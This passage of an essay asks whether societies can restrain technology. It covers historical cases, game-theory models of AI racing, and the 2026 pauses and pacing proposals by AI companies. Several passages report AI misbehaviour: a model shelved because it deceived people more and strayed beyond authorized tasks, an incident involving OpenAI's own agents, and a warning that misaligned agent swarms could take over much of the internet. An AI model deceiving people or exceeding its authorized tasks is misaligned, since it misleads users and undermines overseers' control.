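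However, all of this restraint came after the weapon existed. The five countries that had it by 1964 all still have it, and SIPRI estimates the world total at 12,187 warheads. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars draw from this history, finds that most treat the plan as a cautionary tale. One lesson is that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. The later arrangements are also weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and in May a third Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row closed without a final document. The nuclear record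 is therefore good evidence that governments can limit how many countries have a powerful technology, but not that they can prevent its development.

Governments have had more success with a less important weapon, lasers designed to blind people permanently, which they agreed to ban in October 1995. A Chinese company was already marketing a portable one, and the Pentagon cancelled a similar American project that autumn. The ban took effect in 1998, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. There are no inspectors to enforce it, but armies gave up little by complying. They had other ways to stop an enemy, and they kept their lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporary dazzling. Generals also did not want thousands of their own troops blinded.

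### Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and modified crops

Societies can forgo a civilian technology for a long time when it has good substitutes and the disadvantage of going without it is bearable. Opponents stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The deaths are mainly from air pollution, since coal and gas were the usual substitutes.

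Restricting nuclear power also made it a worse technology. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa explains that each doubling of nuclear capacity used to cut the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. Around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, giving engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Subsidies had the opposite effect on solar power. So a technology that looks too expensive to be worth having may be expensive because people held it back.

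Supersonic airliners are a more doubtful example. The US Congress cut off funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, after protests about noise and doubts about cost, and in 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flights over land. Britain and France built Concorde anyway. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, compared with seven or eight for other aircraft, and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 aircraft entered airline service. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, so it might have struggled even without objections to its noise. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the 1973 ban.

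Europe and the United States took different paths on genetically modified crops. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton now comes from modified varieties. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998. It started again in 2004, after the United States had complained to the World Trade Organization, but European farmers still grow almost none apart from one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. By using conventional seed, they give up some savings on pest and weed control. Europe also imports a lot of modified soya for its animals, so its policy mainly changed where the crops grow. Still, two rich trading partners have farmed differently for 30 years, which is evidence against the idea that all societies adopt roughly the same technologies.

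### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite three failures besides nuclear weapons. In one, Catholic monarchs in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries tried to control printing through licences and censorship but did not stop the spread of Protestantism. The monarchs only wanted to control what people printed, however, and were often glad to use presses themselves. They also did not fail everywhere, since Protestantism never took hold in Spain or Italy, where censorship worked alongside the Inquisition. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not run a press for books in Turkish until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about whether this was because sultans forbade it or because readers were content with books copied by scribes.

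Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery at home is a stronger example for those who doubt that governments can contain a technology. Parliament banned the export of some textile machines from 1774 and also barred skilled workers from emigrating. In 1789 Samuel Slater left for America, having memorized the design of the latest spinning machines, and soon had them running in Rhode Island. Smugglers took other designs to the European continent. Britain let its workers leave in 1824 and gave up the machinery ban in 1843. The bans may have slowed Britain's competitors, but they couldn't keep secret a machine that one emigrant could rebuild from memory.

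American controls on encryption collapsed faster. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but investigators dropped the best-known case, Zimmermann's, in 1996 without bringing charges. His supporters had meanwhile printed the program's code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Hardly anyone bought phones with the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to listen in. By 2000 officials had lifted most of the controls. To meet the export rules, however, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into software for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it on many websites.

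These cases fit Mechanize's rule fairly well, but how easily the technologies could be copied may have mattered as much as how useful they were. Books, machine designs and computer code all let people copy a technology cheaply and in secret. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful, at least to some governments, but they are hard to make in secret, and only nine countries have them.

### How researchers chose their cases

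A systematic survey would help, because anyone can pick examples that suit an argument. Two projects have begun this work. In one, Maas collects cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology. His list includes the physicist Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. He distinguishes causes ranging from treaties and fear of the risks to bureaucratic infighting and failure to notice an opportunity. In a later comment, Maas counted about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more study.

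Grace's group uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held off because of harm to others. According to the page for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group's researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then choose a promising one to investigate. Jeffrey Heninger has completed three case studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials.

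Geoengineering to cool the planet, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Heninger's study suggests that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. But ethics boards have strong reasons for caution, because people blame them when a trial goes wrong and rarely when one never takes place.

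Examples picked for their promise can show that restraint happens, but not how often. Some of Maas's cases may also be technologies that failed because they worked poorly, as Dafoe suspects of early electric cars. Maas mentions that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries were also heavy and ran down quickly. Even if three-quarters of his 160 candidates failed for technical reasons, 40 would remain, enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens.

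Maas worries about the opposite bias, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but hear little, if anything, about weapons that were never built. Historians may also conclude that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both biases are probably real, and it is hard to say which is larger.

Korzekwa notes another problem with his group's own cases, which is that it is often unclear who would have received the benefits. Faster vaccines would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not to Pfizer. A company needs little restraint to forgo money it would not have received anyway. AI companies expect to keep much of what their systems earn, so they have a financial incentive to proceed that many of the actors in these cases lacked.

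Grace's own *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) concludes more boldly that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought". She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. The penicillin delay counts against the claim that valuable inventions arrive as soon as they can, though it was not restraint, since nobody meant to cause it.

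### The conditions for lasting restraint

Five conditions recur in the cases where restraint lasted, though no case has all of them. Frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) meets most of them only partly.

| Condition | Where it helped | Frontier AI: in favour of restraint | Frontier AI: against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak immediate advantage | Cloning, blinding lasers | A system its makers can't control may be worth little to them | Each new model already earns money and has military uses |
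| Visible facilities | Nuclear weapons | Training takes huge data centres | A finished model runs on a few chips |
| Few suppliers | Nuclear weapons | A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips | Chips already sold are harder to trace |
| Shared fear | Recombinant DNA, blinding lasers | Many AI researchers and company heads warn of catastrophe | Governments also fear falling behind |
| Available substitutes | Nuclear power, modified crops | Specialised AI could supply some of the benefits | Nothing else promises to do nearly every job |

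The first condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Maas observes that people found it easier to abandon technologies that needed long, uncertain development and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies can sell every intermediate version. Grace answers that an AI likely to destroy its makers has no value to them, so nobody has an economic incentive to build it. That argument works only if the makers believe the particular system they are about to train is that dangerous.

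Facilities and suppliers give more reason for hope. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize), examines them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on this concentration, and would ban research into making chips that inspectors can't track.

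A ban can fail when violations are hard to see, as happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran an enormous programme, much of it in plants that could pass for civilian ones. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) nonetheless counts biological weapons among the technologies that people invented but did not fully deploy, and treats that record as a reason to think humanity might slow AI too. Data centres are easy to see, but Korzekwa notes that from outside, one training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need access to the chips themselves.

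AI also becomes harder to control once someone has trained it. The files of a top open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so they are easy to copy, like the encryption software PGP. Peter Barnett doubts that a government could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Limits on a dangerous model would therefore have to apply before training, when building it still takes a large and conspicuous effort, as an atomic bomb does.

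Progress in software also makes limits on AI harder to enforce by watching large facilities. By various estimates, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training it in the same time would take about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. A treaty that limits only large data centres could therefore become useless within a few years unless it also restricts research, though the estimates vary too widely to say when.

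Shared fear of a technology can arise quickly, but it can also fade. For decades climate scientists treated research on geoengineering as taboo. After the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Such norms work best in a young field with little money at stake, which AI no longer is. Company heads endorsed a slowdown in 2026, but they fear their rivals as well as the technology, which makes it harder for them to slow down.

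Even restraint as successful as nuclear non-proliferation might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa points out that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a treaty that limited the number of builders to nine, the current number of nuclear-armed states, would have failed. For people who worry mainly about lost jobs or concentrated power, less complete restraint could still count as success.

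### Lovely's case that AGI is not inevitable

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in a Guardian article, partly reprinted in his newsletter *Obsolete* in July 2025, that human-level AI is not inevitable, because technology results from deliberate choices and people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. He published a book, also called *Obsolete*, in 2026. He writes in *Help me launch Obsolete* that he first had to convince himself of this, and that the Nuclear Freeze movement helped. This mass campaign of the early 1980s demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. President Ronald Reagan, who had begun with a military build-up, signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles.

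This is good evidence that public pressure can help change a government's mind within a few years. It is uncertain how much of the change was due to the movement, since the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a deal. The freeze itself never happened. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, which made the missiles easier to give up. Lovely wants companies to stop building AGI altogether, at least until they have shown that it is safe and won public consent. No campaign has achieved that with a technology governments thought decisive.

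His proposal does address the lack of substitutes. On the podcast *Complex Systems* he said he wanted more tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks even people who hate AI would welcome them. Such tools might satisfy many people who support AGI because they hope it will cure diseases. They would be much less useful to a company that wants to replace its staff, or to an army that expects its enemy to have something better.

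## Competition, and whether AI developers can slow down

A company may keep racing even though it would prefer everybody to slow down, because it expects its rivals to carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many American AI developers think progress may soon have to slow, but each expects to fall behind if it slows alone. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. It may instead be an assurance game, which looks similar from outside but is much easier to escape.

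### Two companies deciding whether to slow down

Suppose that only two companies, A and B, build advanced AI, and that each must either slow down or race. If both slow down, they share the market and have time to make their systems safe, so each scores 3 points. If both race, they share the market but cut corners on safety, so each scores 1. If only one races, it takes nearly all the customers and scores 4, while the other scores 0. These numbers are invented for illustration.

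| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because B reasons the same way and they end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

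Now suppose both companies come to believe that racing has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. That halves the expected score of anyone who races:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Racing alone now earns A 2 points, less than the 3 it gets if both companies slow down. But if B races, A still prefers to race, because racing earns it half a point and slowing down earns it nothing. Each company wants to do whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game.

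If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A expects 3p points from slowing and 2p + 0.5(1 − p) from racing, so slowing is better when p is above one third. If each company puts the chance that the other will slow down at 20%, both race, although each would have slowed down if it had trusted the other.

Inspectors can solve that problem. Once they show A that B has slowed down, p rises close to 1 and A slows down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors alone don't help, because A can get 4 points by racing once it knows that B has slowed down. Somebody also has to punish racing. A fine of 2 points would cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 2, and for racing together from 1 to −1, so slowing down would be better for A whatever B does. Whoever imposes the fine has to know who raced, so verification is still necessary.

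Companies that face the same choice every year may be able to punish each other for racing. If A races while B slows, A gains 1 extra point that year. But if B responds by racing from then on, A gets 1 point a year instead of 3. The threat of this response deters A only if the later years matter to it. A company that expects AI to start improving itself may think that one year of racing would put it permanently ahead, in which case the threat would not deter it.

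With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma turns into an assurance game once the chance of disaster passes 25%, because 75% of 4 is 3. So if two companies have identical finances, one that puts the chance at 10% will race even if its rival is certain to slow down, while one that puts it at 50% will slow down if it can trust its rival to do the same. Inspectors would then only confirm to the cautious company that its rival is racing.

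Chief executives' public statements don't show which game their companies are in. In both tables, a company scores higher when its rival slows down, even if the company itself intends to race, so an executive who planned to cheat would also call for a slowdown. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which teams decide how much safety to give up, not just whether to race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first to finish wins. Each team has a random level of skill and then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability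 that its AI causes no disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", or how much they mind losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, while at 1, it sees a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 1, the follower would accept any risk to win, so the leader can go no higher than a safety level of 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.4. The follower would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win. It would rather let the leader win, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, and half of 0.4 is 0.2. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team can be more careful when it is further ahead.

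Armstrong and his co-authors found that having more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

The teams in this model learn only how capable their rivals are, and they have no way to make a deal. Inspectors in an assurance game show whether a rival is keeping its side of a deal. The result is therefore less an argument against inspectors than a warning against companies publishing how advanced their systems are before they have agreed on any limits.

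The assumption that safety always slows a team down is easier to dispute. Amodei says Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because staff and customers reward them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, with safety standards he considers woefully inadequate for that, and so pushes others to race there too. Recruits may well reward a company for better testing, but they seem less likely to reward one for a slowdown that could leave it behind its rivals.

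### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium.

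Amodei still thinks a six-month pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thinks researchers would have had little to study. He compares this to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about research is fair, but governments might have used the six months to prepare. The letter also had a more practical weakness. It called for a verifiable pause but offered no inspectors, so a company that stopped would have had to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too.

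*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the same period, would have had developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together if they found them. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But it is easy to agree to such a rule when no developer has yet failed the test.

By 2026 the leading companies were making such proposals themselves. On 4 June Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI which can fully build its own successors may make it more likely that humans lose control. The company pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would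 never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. Such a promise is sensible in an assurance game, but it has no effect until somebody can show that the others have slowed down.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. A presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that companies now face one in practice. The withdrawal shows that a government can use existing powers to stop the sale of a frontier model within days. It is much weaker evidence that a government could slow the building of the next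 one, because the export controls were applied to finished models.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped word it.

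Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

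He thinks the signatories said as much as they could without losing important names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought they had softened the message too much. He complained, among other things, that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or the end of humanity, so people with very different fears could sign the same sentence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also points out that the signatories disagreed among themselves. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want a way to slow AI development, but not that they agree on when to use it.

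### What the companies did next

OpenAI had already begun to slow some of its work. Altman said in July that a security incident involving the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause training. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say in a later company statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". These may be separate pauses or parts of one long one, so it is hard to say how much time OpenAI gave up.

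In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). About a week later, Altman told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was also short of computing power after launching GPT-6 Astra and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of chips gives up less by training more slowly, though Altman's concern may still be sincere.

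Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its practices from inside.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

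Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once. They are the inspectors in the assurance game, and they may be more useful than satellites or power meters because they can see what a company does with its chips. The agreement between companies is harder because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants governments involved. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since legislation takes time.

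Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the plan, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Three days later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI must set its pace based on safety, not business pressure.

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety and a signatory of the July statement, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. The Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI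 gave up a product it had planned to sell, which is better evidence of restraint than a statement. But a model that ignores instructions is also a worse product, and OpenAI had other models to sell before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said the delay in pretraining would last from November to January, or longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its security and safety work by then. The company had also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

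Amodei also outlined a law covering risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. His speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. Either wait would slow research less than its length suggests, because researchers could keep using the previous model and would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

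Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours later. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want companies to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of ability. They suggest measuring ability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. At the first threshold, companies would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

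Their complaint closely fits an assurance game. They say OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. As a first step, they decided to publish the company's perplexity results over time. If rivals join an agreement based on that measure, the figures will help everyone check compliance. If none do, OpenAI will mostly have told them how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that knowing this could make them less careful.

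### How much six weeks is worth

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". He writes in the same passage that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead over US rivals and 12% to 23% of the lead over China. By that measure, Anthropic has put a good part of its position at risk.

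The same figures imply a limit to what one company can achieve by pausing. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of the next company and stops for a year, while everyone else continues as before. After three months, the next company reaches the leader's old position. The world gets the next level of AI three months late, and the other nine months badly hurt the leader without slowing the frontier any further. A company that isn't in front may not delay the frontier at all. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's pause may have little effect on when the world gets the next level of ability.

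If every American company stopped together, their lead over China would limit how long they could stop. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow one year at most, unless China slowed down too or the lead grew. This helps explain why he wants both talks with China and tighter controls on chips. American companies could have more time than this, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and might slow down without new ones. They could also have less time if Chinese companies stole unreleased American models.

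Smaller experiments continue during a six-week delay in training and will make up for part of the lost time, Amodei says in a footnote described by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. If these staff stay in their new jobs, the move could matter more in the long run than when training starts.

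By early December, nobody could say whether the delay had changed the course of AI. Anthropic had not yet started the postponed training run, and no rival had announced a matching delay. To judge the effect of Anthropic's delay, outsiders would also need to know when the next model would otherwise have appeared and whether the extra time had made it safer.

### Reasons to doubt the companies

Anthropic first sold shares to the public eleven days before the second essay came out, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the essay. Tech Trenches suspects the delay was marketing. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. It had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, as a business risk, before Amodei presented it publicly as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing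 products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the share sale.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might simply have been between rounds of pretraining. Another commenter replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly.

Parts of the sceptical case are weaker than they look. Tech Trenches accepts that something really was delayed, because a company that lies to investors in a share prospectus risks legal trouble. It also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain why the price rose. The releases don't contradict Amodei's proposal, which never asked companies to stop selling models, but they do show how narrow it is. The sceptics' best point is that outsiders cannot check the delay. METR's evaluators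 could confirm it from inside Anthropic, but only if the company lets them publish enough for others to judge, and it redacted much of the evidence behind their autumn report.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model, from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company gave up more before the slowdown became a public cause than it did afterwards. This counts against the idea that it holds back only for publicity, though the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own.

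Other critics think the leading companies want rules that will protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, wrote that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, and that those companies would end up writing them. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not about the officials who would be able to switch it off. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance similarly said that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

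The suspicion is reasonable, since established firms in many industries have used regulation this way. But some of Amodei's proposals would be odd choices for a company trying to protect itself. His waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power against a company the government dislikes.

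Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams quotes safety experts who say it would not prevent the most dangerous advances, and Casar repeated his call for a ban. Another objection is that if Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, they should stop now. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends them with a rough calculation. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and 60% when a rival does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The reasoning works if those numbers are right, but every company can believe that it is the careful one. If they all do, each can cite safety as a reason to keep going, and the race continues.

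### What governments could add

A government could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a safer game by punishing companies that race, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the president has dismissed calls for regulation and that federal legislation has largely stalled. One reason for caution is that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios. Another is fear of China, although the White House has agreed with Beijing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of a limit on training, but the two governments would need some such channel before they could discuss one.

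Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could veto what they pass. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to pacing AI development, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

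Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is even roughly right, that danger could arrive while AI companies are constrained only by their voluntary promises and the government's existing powers.

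## What a choice could change, and for how long

People can try to steer four things: when new AI models arrive, the order in which technologies arrive, the kind of AI that companies build, and who gains power from it. If every AI company slowed down, the next generation of models would arrive later, but nothing else about them would have to change.

Delaying AI also has drawbacks. A patient whom an AI-designed drug could save in 2032 may not live long enough to take the same drug in 2042. Most people who want a delay therefore want to use the time for something, such as making AI safer or deciding who should control it. The companies' own slowdowns in 2026 gave them at most a few months for this.

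### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he paired it with the conjecture that, unless research more or less stops, people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could give them. This conjecture fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, but even if it is true, people can still influence which technologies they invent first.

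Bostrom's example is superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, which would let machines build objects atom by atom. Suppose each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (the numbers are invented), and that a superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 90%. So the order in which technologies arrive can be a reason to develop the more powerful one sooner rather than to be cautious.

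Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a defensive version called d/acc in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as faster vaccines, secure hardware, and software whose correctness a computer can prove. Countries can start on these without a treaty, because a country with better vaccines is better off whatever its rivals do.

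In July 2026 Buterin wrote that he had no idea whether superintelligence was coming soon or AI would remain a normal technology, and that defensive work was worth doing either way. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and agrees that the work is good, but thinks it would fall far short if superintelligence came. Buterin had already suggested a stronger measure in January 2025, which was to make chips that need fresh permission every week from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could then cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

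It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. AI that finds security holes helps a company repair its software but also helps a criminal break into it. Who benefits more depends partly on who gets the AI first, and its developer can decide that.

### The kind of AI that companies build

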